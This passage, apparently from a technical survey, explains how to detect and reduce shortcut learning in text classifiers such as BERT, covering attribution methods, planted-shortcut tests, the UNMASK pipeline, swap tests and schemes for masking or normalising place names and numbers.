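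The z test and the odds ratio produce the list, both for single tokens and for types such as "any place name". The list may run to hundreds of entries, too many to edit carefully, so the analyst needs a way to pick out the ones that affect the model's predictions.

### Scoring tokens with gradients

Attribution gives each token in a text a score for its contribution to the prediction. Many methods use the *gradient*, the rates at which the output would change if each input number changed slightly. BERT receives each token as a vector of several hundred numbers, so each token has several hundred rates, which the analyst has to combine into one score. The length of the vector of rates (the square root of the sum of their squares) preserves large rates of either sign, whereas averaging lets them cancel. For example, rates of 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, but the vector containing them has length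 0.42.

Gradients become uninformative when the classifier is nearly certain. Suppose a simple classifier adds 3.0 to a hotel review's score for "spotless" and 1.6 for "Leeds", and turns the total of 4.6 into a 0.99 probability that the review is positive. The curve that maps scores to probabilities is almost flat there, so a slight change to either token barely affects the output, and both gradients are close to zero.

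*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by averaging the gradient over many points between an uninformative baseline and the actual text. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The score for input number i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average over k = 1 … m of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + (k/m)(x − b)

where x is the text, b the baseline, f the classifier's output and m the number of steps. Adding up the scores for a token's numbers gives the token's score. In the example, the probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.99, and the method assigns 0.32 of that rise to "spotless" and 0.17 to "Leeds". With enough steps, the scores always add up to the total change in the output.

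The straight line from baseline to text is only one possible path, however. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also give scores that add up, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the mathematical arguments for integrated gradients assume a path fixed in advance.

Deleting "Leeds" would reduce the total to 3.0 and the probability to 0.95. The probability falls by only 0.04, less than the name's score of 0.17, because "spotless" is almost enough by itself to produce the original probability. A high attribution is therefore a reason to edit the token and measure the effect, because the score doesn't show what an edit would do.

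### Which attribution method to trust

Attribution methods can disagree about how much a name influenced a prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The length of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, integrated gradients gave it a middling one, and the other two methods gave it the lowest.

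Researchers tested methods for finding shortcuts by planting some and checking which methods found them. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts, set each copy's label by those tokens, and added the copies to the original datasets, making them 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the token affected the label only if a second one was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. This is closer to a film rating, since the 3 in "3 out of 10" means little without the words around it.

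BERT models trained on these data labelled at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the first group must have used the planted tokens. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on IMDB reviews.

| Method | One token | Token with a second one present | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
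| Gradient, length | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Gradient, average | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients, padding-token baseline | 28% | 47% | 27% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99% | 77% | 71% |

LIME blanks out random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting predictions. The simplest method did best, and integrated gradients could be nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on the choice of baseline. But the ranking doesn't carry over to other architectures. In an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient length found only about half of the planted tokens in the two-token versions, while gradient times input was perfect on single tokens. Each result comes from a single training run.

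An analyst with a newer model can repeat the procedure with an invented town or number and use the attribution method that finds it. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) proposes computing attributions on the same texts after every pass through the training data. This could show when a model starts to rely on a place name, if the attribution method can detect that reliance.

### Tracing predictions back to the training texts

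Attribution on a test text can highlight "8/10" without showing where the model learned to use it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined token scores with *instance attribution*, which looks for the training texts that most influenced a prediction. They tried two measures of influence. One uses gradients to estimate how much the prediction depends on each training text. The other picks the training texts whose representations in BERT's last layer are closest to the test text's.

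The combined method ranks the training texts by influence, takes the top and bottom 10%, and uses gradients or integrated gradients to find the most important token in each text. It then lists the tokens that come up most often. A variant trains a simple word-count classifier to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential and lists the words with the highest weights.

One test of these methods used 100 IMDB reviews that each contained a score. A method succeeded on a review if it ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens.

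| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.7% |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | 20% |
| Gardner and colleagues' z statistic | 0% |
| Gradients | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similar training texts + integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similar training texts + gradients | 84% |
| Gradient-based influence + gradients | 98% |
| Similar training texts + word-count classifier | 99% |

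Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that the combined methods can't be compared directly with PMI and the z statistic, because the combined methods were given reviews chosen to contain the shortcut. PMI and the z statistic each produce one list for the whole training set, so PMI's 20% means that one of its top five tokens was a number. The z statistic's list had scores in the top ten but not the top five. An analyst who read further down the list, or counted all scores as one type of token, would find them without using an attribution method.

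The 99% is also the best of six combinations tried on the same 100 reviews, and the worst scored 48%. But Bastings and colleagues point out that the gradient scores in this experiment were averages, which performed poorly in their own test, so the 64% and 78% may understate what attribution alone can do.

Finding a score among the top tokens does not show that it decides the label. Integrated gradients highlighted a number in 78 of these reviews, but deleting the score changed only nine predictions.

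Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find planted shortcuts (adjectives, pronouns or common first names) by inspecting ten misclassified reviews per task. They found 47% of the shortcuts with the combined method, 32% with integrated gradients and 4% with influential training texts alone. With so few participants, the gap between the first two is only suggestive. The low result for training texts alone is more convincing, because a reader given a long review isn't shown which word made it influential.

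### A random word as the control

A flip rate, the share of labels that change after masking, means little without a control. In an experiment with hateful and offensive tweets, Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced tokens that attribution had highlighted with BERT's mask token and counted how many labels changed. As a control, they masked random tokens and averaged the result over ten runs.

| Masked token | Predictions changed |
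|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| Random token | 1.8% |

The 12.7% for "the" is the clearest sign of a shortcut, because the word doesn't affect whether a tweet is hateful. "White" is harder to judge because it may be part of the insult in a racist tweet, and removing it could change the correct label.

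Masking a random token is a rough control for masking a town, since the token may be a fragment of a name in one tweet and a comma in the next. A better control is to mask another noun that is about as common and appears in the same texts. As Bastings and colleagues note, the model doesn't see the mask token during fine-tuning, so masking tests the response to an unfamiliar symbol as well as the loss of a word. Replacing one town with another avoids this problem.

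### Using a second dataset to sort the candidates

Attribution highlights genuine words such as "delicious" as readily as shortcuts such as "Leeds", so someone still has to separate the two. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) automated much of this sorting in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. In one error they illustrate, a sentiment classifier labels a sentence about the benefits of the New York subway as negative because "New York Subway" often occurred with that label in training.

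One method first scores each token by how much attention BERT gives it when making a prediction, averaged over all texts, with a penalty for rare tokens. It then runs the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task and keeps tokens that matter much more in the first. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only in reviews of films. Finally, it replaces each remaining token with close synonyms and keeps the tokens whose replacement changes accuracy most. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction for one kitchen review from negative to positive.

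Three paid annotators judged whether each word on the resulting lists determined the sentiment. The table shows what share of the top 50 tokens they judged to be shortcuts after each step.

| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

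Each added step improved the score or left a perfect score unchanged, but two thirds of the final list for film reviews were still genuine words. The kitchen list included many brand names, such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference. The scores were 34% for film reviews and 60% for Yelp.

The comparison works only if the second dataset lacks the shortcut. If hotel and restaurant reviews of Leeds are both mostly positive, the name matters to the classifier in both datasets and looks like a genuine signal. Ravuru and Srivastava make this objection and add that datasets collected by the same procedure tend to share their biases. Synonym replacement is also awkward for numbers and places. A town has no synonym, and replacing it with another town changes the facts in the sentence, so someone must check that the label still holds.

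### Patterns written as code

The most complete automatic test is UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026. Besides single tokens, it can test any pattern that a line of code can detect. It works as follows for natural language inference, with classifiers trained on MultiNLI:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not".
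2. A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. After the removal of duplicates and unusable patterns, 172 of 625 remain.
3. The program runs the count test described earlier (Fisher's exact test) on 70% of the examples and repeats it on the other 30%. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns that pass and is less strict than Bonferroni's. The ten best by odds ratio, coverage and precision go on.
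4. The program takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier doesn't choose the associated label more often here than where the pattern is absent, the pattern drops out.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right label. The Python line confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without knowing the intended answer.
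6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. It counts the pattern as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p below 0.01.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts in three training runs each. Four of them show how little the odds ratio says about use:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change, points | Used by |
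|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

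Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. That is true in general, but this row is weak support for it, and it is safer to treat the result as inconclusive. The average drop was larger than for the pattern above it, which BERT did use. It was not statistically significant because there were only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss an effect of the observed size about two times in three. With the same average and spread, roughly 70 pairs would have been enough for a significant result in BERT.

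A more serious worry is that some edits changed the right answer. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The correct label stayed the same in 94 of them, but in only 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI. If one edit in ten changes the label, and an accurate classifier responds with a drop of 80 points, that alone lowers the average by 8 points, as much as several of the effects in the table. However, the five MultiNLI failures were borderline cases, and RoBERTa hardly reacted to some of the edits that moved BERT, although it is the more accurate model and should have reacted at least as strongly to real changes of label.

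On CivilComments, both classifiers used all ten patterns, six of which contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Removing religious words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points. However, the rewriting model removes all the verified patterns in a comment at once, so the change is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. When it removed patterns one at a time, interjections no longer passed the test for BERT.

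For sentiment, BERT used none of the five patterns tested on SST-2 and none of the eight tested on IMDB, all of which were groups of sentiment words such as "awesome" and "brilliant". BERT may still take these words into account. Each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so other words still expressed it and BERT could make the same prediction from them. The result comes from one training run.

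The IMDB result also doesn't rule out reliance on numbers. None of the ten patterns selected for IMDB mentioned a number, so the editing step never tested review scores. UNMASK didn't single out numerals or place names in any of its tests on classifiers. In a separate analysis of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, it found that answers with more than five numeric characters had 3.4 times the odds of rejection in one category, but that analysis involved no classifier. UNMASK's format suits both token types, since a line of Python can look for a number followed by "/10" or for any town on a list. An analyst who suspects either type should add those lines by hand.

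Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to rebalance training. On HANS, a test set where relying on shared words often leads to the wrong answer, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about one point. On CivilComments, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On IMDB, where they had confirmed no pattern, rebalancing brought no consistent gain.

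A line of code can't capture a shortcut based on topic or style, and an edit can't hold everything else in a text fixed. A finding of "not used" applies only to the patterns someone specified.

### A swap test worked through

For place names, an analyst can run a simpler version by hand. Suppose she wants to test the invented hotel-review classifier. She takes 200 held-back reviews that mention a town in passing and leaves out any in which the town matters, such as "Venice it is not". In each review she replaces the town with one whose training reviews leaned the other way. In a fresh copy of the same review, she replaces a neutral word with another of the same kind, such as "Tuesday" with "Thursday". The invented results are:

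| Edit | Changed predictions | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town replaced | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Control word replaced | 4 of 200 | 2% | 1% to 5% |

Since both edits use the same reviews, she should compare them review by review. If two reviews' predictions flipped under both edits, 22 flipped only under the town edit and two only under the control edit. If both edits were equally likely to flip a prediction, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 28,000 tests. The difference in flip rates is 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15.

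With only 50 reviews and the same rates, she would see six flips in one direction and one in the other. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in eight, so the smaller test would be inconclusive. The larger test covers only one trained model, so she should repeat it after retraining with a different random seed.

The result shows that the classifier is sensitive to towns. To see whether the training counts explain this, she can check the direction of the changes. If predictions become more negative when a town with mostly bad reviews replaces one with mostly good reviews, a frequency shortcut is the likely explanation. If the direction is unrelated to the counts, the cause may be an association from pretraining or instability.

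### What spoils a swap test

Some edits change the correct label. A review that calls a room "cheap for London" no longer means the same thing if London is replaced with a town where rooms cost half as much. If this happens in 3% of the 200 reviews, six of the 24 flips could be correct. A second person should therefore label a sample of the edited texts without seeing the predictions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a study of classifiers that take both images and text, also warns that a flipped prediction doesn't prove the edit was valid.

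The replacement may also be rarer than the original. If "Goole" replaces "Leeds", the prediction may change just because "Goole" is less common in the training data and the tokeniser may split it into pieces. The replacement should appear about as often in the training set as the original and have about as many tokens. Swapping in both directions also helps, because an effect of rarity shouldn't simply reverse when "Leeds" replaces "Goole".

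A badly chosen replacement can also hide a shortcut. If 75% of the training reviews for each of Leeds and York are positive, swapping one name for the other will not change the prediction, however much the classifier relies on them. Swapping towns also cannot show whether the classifier relies on the presence of a place name, because the edited text still contains one. To test for that, the analyst can replace "a hotel in Leeds" with "a hotel in the city centre" or, for numbers, "2 nights" with "a couple of nights".

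Averaging the results can hide the effect of swapping names. If swaps raise the probability of a positive label by 20 points in half the reviews and lower it by 20 in the other half, the average change is zero. Accuracy can also stay the same if as many predictions become right as become wrong. Counting flipped predictions avoids this cancellation but misses shifts that don't cross the cut-off, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.60. The analyst should therefore record the change in probability for each text and group the changes by original prediction and by the skew of the two names.

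An overall flip rate can also hide errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose the 200 texts were flood messages, the classifier had marked 60 of them as urgent, and all 24 flips went from urgent to not urgent. The flip rate would still be 12%, but changing the town would have removed the urgent label from 40% of the messages that had it.

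## How masking and normalising work, and what they leave in the text

When a test shows that a classifier relies on place names or numbers, the most direct remedy is to change those tokens before the text reaches the classifier. *Masking* deletes a token or replaces it with a placeholder, such as [LOC] for a place. *Normalising* replaces different forms with one standard form that keeps some of their information, such as the number of digits. Both change only the text, so engineers can use them with any model, but schemes differ a good deal in what they keep.

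The table shows how nine schemes would change this invented sentence from a local news report: "On 4 March the mayor of Leeds promised £40,200, but Leeds has received nothing." For the overlap-aware tags, the sentence is evidence for checking the claim "Leeds received £40,200".

| Scheme | Output | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | On the mayor of promised, but has received nothing. | The other words, with gaps in the grammar |
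| One generic mask | On [REDACTED] the mayor of [REDACTED] promised [REDACTED], but [REDACTED] has received nothing. | Where something is missing |
| Type tags | On [DATE] the mayor of [LOC] promised [MONEY], but [LOC] has received nothing. | What kind of thing is missing |
| Numbered tags | On [DATE1] the mayor of [LOC1] promised [MONEY1], but [LOC1] has received nothing. | Also that both places are the same |
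| Overlap-aware tags | On [DATE-e1] the mayor of [LOC-c1] promised [MONEY-c1], but [LOC-c1] has received nothing. | Also that the claim has the same place and amount |
| Broader class | On 4 March the mayor of [ENGLISH-CITY] promised £40,200, but [ENGLISH-CITY] has received nothing. | The country and the kind of place |
| Digit shape | On [X] March the mayor of Leeds promised £[XX,XXX], but Leeds has received nothing. | Rough size of each number |
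| Noun-phrase normalisation | On "A" the mayor of "B" promised "C", but "B" has received nothing. | Repetition, but not type |
| Random replacement | On 19 June the mayor of Hull promised £71,500, but Hull has received nothing. | Type, repetition and natural wording, with false facts |

### Tags and how much they distinguish

Deletion is the crudest option. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) used it as a baseline in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, where it turned the claim "With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service" into "With, the entered commercial service". The gap in a phrase such as "the mayor of promised" also shows that a name was removed.

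Type tags repair the grammar but merge everything of one type. If the claim were "Hull received £40,200", its masked form would be "[LOC] received [MONEY]", the same as for the claim about Leeds. The evidence contradicts the Leeds claim but has no bearing on the Hull one. Numbering the tags separately in each text doesn't help, since both towns would become [LOC1]. Suntwal and colleagues therefore number entities across the claim and evidence together. An entity in the claim gets a tag with a "c" and keeps it wherever it recurs in the evidence, while entities found only in the evidence get an "e". The match has to be exact, so £40,200 and "about £40,000" would get different tags, and the information that they are close would be lost. These tags also make the overlap between claim and evidence very easy to detect, and word overlap was one of the shortcuts that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed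 in BERT.

Numbered tags depend on recognising repeated mentions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger et al., 2026) uses them to pretrain models that can't recall facts about named people and places. Its method doesn't work out which expressions refer to the same person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally get differently numbered tags. It leaves numbers and dates in the text because they may be crucial to understanding it.

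Suntwal and colleagues also tried a more drastic version that replaces ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad classes of meaning. "Entered" became "motion", and "flight" wrongly became "cognition". In a hotel review, this method could remove the words that express the opinion.

### Looking up a role or class

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, replaced people's names with the positions listed for them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, or with their occupations if no position was listed. "Barack Obama" in a 2015 article and "Donald Trump" in a 2020 article both become "President of the United States". The "English city" in the table is the same kind of replacement for a place name.

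The lookup can pick the wrong role. One headline about the coronavirus called Narendra Modi "PM", but the program replaced his name with the code for Chief Minister of Gujarat, an office he had left in 2014. In a set of articles about the 2016 American election, the second most common role was Attorney General of Arkansas, presumably because Bill Clinton held that post in the 1970s. Place names are also difficult, because many refer to more than one place. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) counts 8,745 ambiguous names among the 51,249 in its database, or 17.1%.

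A correct lookup can also preserve the shortcut. In Murayama and colleagues' data, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" in the older headlines were in fake headlines, and 98% of the occurrences of "donald trump" in the later posts about COVID-19 were in fake posts. Giving both men the same tag produces a token that predicts "fake" in both collections. That may well help a classifier on the later data, but its predictions would still depend on who is in the story.

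### Digit shapes

In *FiNER*, Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2022) normalised numbers in company filings for a task that attached an accounting label to each figure. BERT splits 9,323.0 into five pieces. The researchers used search patterns to find the numbers and replaced each with either a single [NUM] token or a token for its shape, so that 53.2 became [XX.X] and 40,200.5 became [XX,XXX.X]. The training set contained 214 such shapes.

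A shape keeps the rough size of a number, which sometimes matters, so "we waited 2 minutes" and "we waited 90 minutes" remain different. But £10,000 gets the same shape as £99,999 and a different one from £9,999. Every film score from 1/10 to 9/10 becomes [X]/[XX], which removes the difference between a terrible film and a very good one. A score of 10/10 becomes [XX]/[XX] and remains easy to recognise, so this scheme would leave in place one of the strongest numerical cues that Ross and colleagues found. A search pattern for digits also misses "ten out of ten".

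### Normalising what the context does not predict

Peng and Sun (2023), in *NormNet*, let a language model decide which phrases to replace. Their program finds the noun phrases in a sentence, blanks out one phrase at a time wherever it occurs, and asks a pretrained model how likely the original words are in the blanks. The score of a phrase P is

s(P) = − [1 / (C × |P|)] × Σ log p(token | sentence with P blanked out)

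where C is the number of times the phrase occurs, |P| is its length in tokens, and the sum runs over all the blanked tokens. A high score means that the words are hard to guess, and the program replaces phrases above a threshold with letters from "A" to "Z".

Suppose the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.01 in the first blank of the invented sentence and 0.02 in the second. The score of "Leeds" is then (4.6 + 3.9) / 2, or about 4.3. If "the" and "mayor" get 0.6 and 0.3, the score of "the mayor" is about 0.9. With a threshold of 2, the program would replace "Leeds" and keep "the mayor". Peng and Sun set the threshold so that the program would replace 70% of the named entities in their training sets.

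The method can catch shortcuts that a named-entity recogniser would miss. In Peng and Sun's restaurant data, "coffee" occurred only in positive examples, and the method changed "The coffee is ok, but the service is slow" to "A is ok, but B is slow". However, the score measures how hard a phrase is to predict, not how unevenly it is distributed across labels. In "we could see the Eiffel Tower from our hotel in Paris", the city is easy to predict and would probably stay. Language models also predict common names more easily than rare ones, as the country names in Wikipedia sentences showed, so the 30% that escape replacement probably include many of the names that occur in the most training texts. The method may also remove an unexpected noun that expresses an opinion. Peng and Sun mention that removing "sunshine", for example, can lose useful information.

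### Replacing one name with another

Random replacement uses no placeholders. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) used GPT-3 to list the names in a text and ChatGPT to replace each with another of the same type, for example changing Poland to Germany.

Many of these schemes were designed to protect privacy, which they can do without affecting shortcuts at all. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes a program that chooses a substitute for a name once and reuses it throughout a collection. If "Leeds" always becomes "Hull", "Hull" now occurs in 15 positive reviews and 5 negative ones, and the classifier can learn the same shortcut from the new name. Two of the schemes compared in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and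 colleagues, 2026) have the same problem. One always replaces "London" with the same random string, such as "Xj92Lp", and the other turns it into "Lo****". Partial hiding does merge a few names ("Leeds" and "Lewes" would both become "Le***"), but most keep a distinct form. The program has to draw a new substitute for every text to break the link between a particular name and a label.

### Preparing the texts and the model

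For most of these schemes, the engineer first runs a named-entity recogniser over every text and chooses which types to mask, which is easy to get wrong. Recognisers trained on OntoNotes, a widely used collection of labelled news and other text, class cities and countries as "geopolitical entities" and keep "location" for features such as mountains and rivers, so a program that masks only locations would leave Leeds in place. Working backwards from the end of each text is simplest, because replacing an early name shifts the position of everything after it.

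Next, the engineer adds the placeholders to the tokeniser's vocabulary. Otherwise the tokeniser may split [LOC] into a bracket, some letters and another bracket. Each new token needs a vector, which normally starts out random and acquires meaning only during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably produces a good enough vector for [LOC] if it occurs in hundreds of texts. Role tokens are harder, because a classifier moved to new data would encounter many that it had never trained on. Between any two of Murayama and colleagues' datasets, 29% to 54% of the roles in one also occurred in the other.

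Giving placeholders a sensible initial vector can make them less unfamiliar to the model. Suntwal and colleagues initialised each numbered tag with the vector for an ordinary word, such as "person", plus a little random noise. Loukas and colleagues pretrained a BERT model on financial documents in which placeholders had replaced every number, which worked somewhat better than learning the placeholders only during fine-tuning. Without such pretraining, the model has not been trained to predict [LOC] from its context, and according to Chiang, that training weakens shortcuts based on single tokens.

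BERT already has a mask token, but it may not work as a generic placeholder, because pretraining trains BERT to predict the missing word from its context. Next to "Eiffel Tower", BERT may well represent the mask token much as it would represent "Paris".

The engineer must mask or normalise texts the same way in training and in use, with the same recogniser and settings. If she masks only the training texts, the classifier will later receive real town names that fine-tuning never covered and that still carry whatever associations pretraining gave them. If she masks only the texts in use, the classifier will receive placeholders whose vectors are still random.

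### Masking the name but not its presence

A type tag hides which place a text mentions, but not that it mentions one. Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts, 500 labelled A and 500 labelled B. "Paris" occurs in 60 of the A texts and 20 of the B texts, while 400 of the A texts and 150 of the B texts contain at least one place name. If every place name is replaced with [LOC], the tag appears in those same 400 A texts and 150 B texts.

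| Token | Texts in A | Texts in B | P(A given token) | z | Accuracy of "A if present, otherwise B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", before masking | 60 | 20 | 75% | 4.5 | 54% |
| [LOC], after masking | 400 | 150 | 73% | 10.7 | 75% |

The skew has hardly changed, but the skewed token now occurs in 550 texts instead of 80. A classifier that used only [LOC] would get 75% of the labels right, compared with 54% for one that used only "Paris". It would correctly label the 400 A texts with a place name and the 350 B texts without one. In the one-weight-per-token classifier described earlier, the first training step would move the weight of [LOC] by 125 units, compared with 20 for "Paris".

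This pattern was in the text before masking. A pretrained model could have learned it from the original names, as BERT did with countries and cities in the planted reviews, but it would have had to learn that the names belong together, which the tag makes unnecessary.

Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets*, observed this in FEVER, a collection of about 145,000 training claims paired with Wikipedia sentences. After masking, 62.4% of the occurrences of the tag for the first person named in a claim were in examples labelled "agree", compared with 55.1% of the whole training set. They conclude that they had removed some biases but "created new ones". It might be more accurate to say that masking uncovered these biases, since the people were just as unevenly distributed across the labels beforehand.

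Random replacement has the same limit. If the program draws each substitute at random from 100 towns, and each text mentions only one place, each town should appear in about four A texts and one or two B texts. On average, 73% of the texts that mention a town are therefore still A texts. Because each town appears in so few texts, some towns will also appear in only one class by chance, unless the program draws new names for every pass through the training data.

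A type tag does remove the shortcut when the skews of individual names cancel out, as in the earlier example of twenty towns. The pooled count shows whether they do before any masking is done. If that count is strongly skewed, the analyst needs a different or additional remedy.

### Names the recogniser misses or mislabels

The calculation for [LOC] assumes a perfect recogniser. Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that theirs had found about 87% of the names. Deußer and colleagues report a figure of over 91% for their tool. The missed names were more likely to be rare, so Cohen and colleagues argue that they contain only a small share of the facts a model could memorise. That argument is less reassuring for shortcuts, because a recogniser that misses a village's name in one text may miss it in many others, and even a rare name can become a shortcut, as the planted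 actors' names did in GPT-2.

Recognisers also disagree about what counts as a place. *Geolocating News about Extreme Climate Events* (2026) ran three of them on German news. Of the 9,231 different place names they found between them, 52% came from only one of the three, most often spaCy. Many of these names were probably rare or doubtful, so the recognisers must disagree less over all mentions, but changing the recogniser would still change the text the classifier receives.

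The errors are uneven across the world. Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, tested recognisers on English-language news from outside Britain and the United States. These are some of their F1 scores, which cover names of all types:

| Recogniser | Usual test set | Asia | Africa | Latin America | Middle East | Indigenous Oceania and Canada |
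|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small | 84.5 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 41.9 |
| spaCy, transformer | 91.7 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 67.6 |
| Flair, large | 91.7 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 80.8 |

spaCy and Flair have different usual test sets and lists of types, so the rows are only roughly comparable. NormNet uses the small spaCy model to find noun phrases and set its threshold. For locations alone, Shan and colleagues report that CoreNLP, an older recogniser, scored 91.4 on its usual test set and 79.7 on the worldwide news. Adding worldwide news to its training data raised the second score to 86.0 and barely changed the first.

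Masking can therefore affect regions unequally. If a recogniser finds "Leeds" every time but often misses the names of Aboriginal communities, the classifier can no longer associate Leeds with a label, but it can still associate those communities with one. Masking names to make a classifier fairer could mainly protect the places that the recogniser's training data already covered well.

Recognisers can also mislabel names. Shan and colleagues cite earlier research in which recognisers labelled "Obama" as a person in a sentence about the Japanese city of that name. They also found that one recogniser labelled Garma, an Indigenous Australian festival, as a location, but labelled the sentence correctly when they replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving". With overlap-aware tags, a single missed name can break the match between two texts. Suntwal and colleagues' recogniser tagged "Airbus A380" in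 the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the tags did not show that both were about the same aircraft. The standard entity types hardly apply to medical texts, and Panenghat and colleagues suspect that this is why masking had so little effect there.

### Clues in the neighbouring words

Even if the recogniser finds every place name, the rest of the text may reveal the place. For example, an invented review might read: "Lovely week in [LOC]. We queued for the Louvre, lunch was 40 euros, and everyone was patient with my French." A program that masks only cities and countries leaves the landmark, the currency and the language, and most readers could identify the place from these. The engineer could mask those types as well, but recognisers are weak on some of them. Shan and colleagues found that a model trained on British news often missed the rupee, the baht and the riyal. Descriptions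 can also identify a place or person without any name, as in Cohen and colleagues' example of the 44th president of "the world's most powerful country", born on an island state.

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) measures such leaks by having a language model try to infer facts about the author, including location, from the meaning, context and style of a text before and after anonymisation. An analyst could similarly train a second classifier to guess the removed town from the masked review. If it does much better than always guessing the most common town, the masked text still contains clues to the place, and the sentiment classifier could be using them.

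The ordinary swap test can't detect reliance on leftover clues or on [LOC] itself. If the recogniser finds both "Leeds" and "Hull", masking turns the original review and the edited one into the same text, so the flip rate is zero whatever the classifier has learned. To test for leftover clues, the analyst has to edit them, for example by changing "40 euros" to "35 pounds" where the price doesn't affect the opinion. To test for reliance on [LOC], she can remove the mention of a place, as she would when testing unmasked names.

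## What masking did to bias and accuracy in experiments

No published study appears to have used paired edits, like those of Ravuru and Srivastava, to test the same kind of classifier with and without masking of numbers or place names, though this would be the most direct way to measure what masking achieves. Most researchers instead train one classifier on the original texts and one on masked texts, compare their accuracy on data from another source or period, and treat a higher score for the masked version as a sign of less bias.

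This inference is shaky because masking can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to names. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) reports higher F1 scores after masking 10% of tokens at random, and attributes the gain to less overfitting. A study of name masking therefore needs a control that masks an equal number of random words. Most lack this control, though Chiang's pretraining experiment had one.

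### Studies that measured the bias itself

A few studies measured reliance on particular words, mostly names of people and groups. *Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection* (Dayanik and Padó, 2020) comes closest to testing frequency shortcuts. A neural model trained to find forward-looking statements by political actors recognised them better when the actor appeared often. Masking proper names and pronouns during training significantly reduced this gap. Overall performance stayed stable, and performance on out-of-domain data improved.

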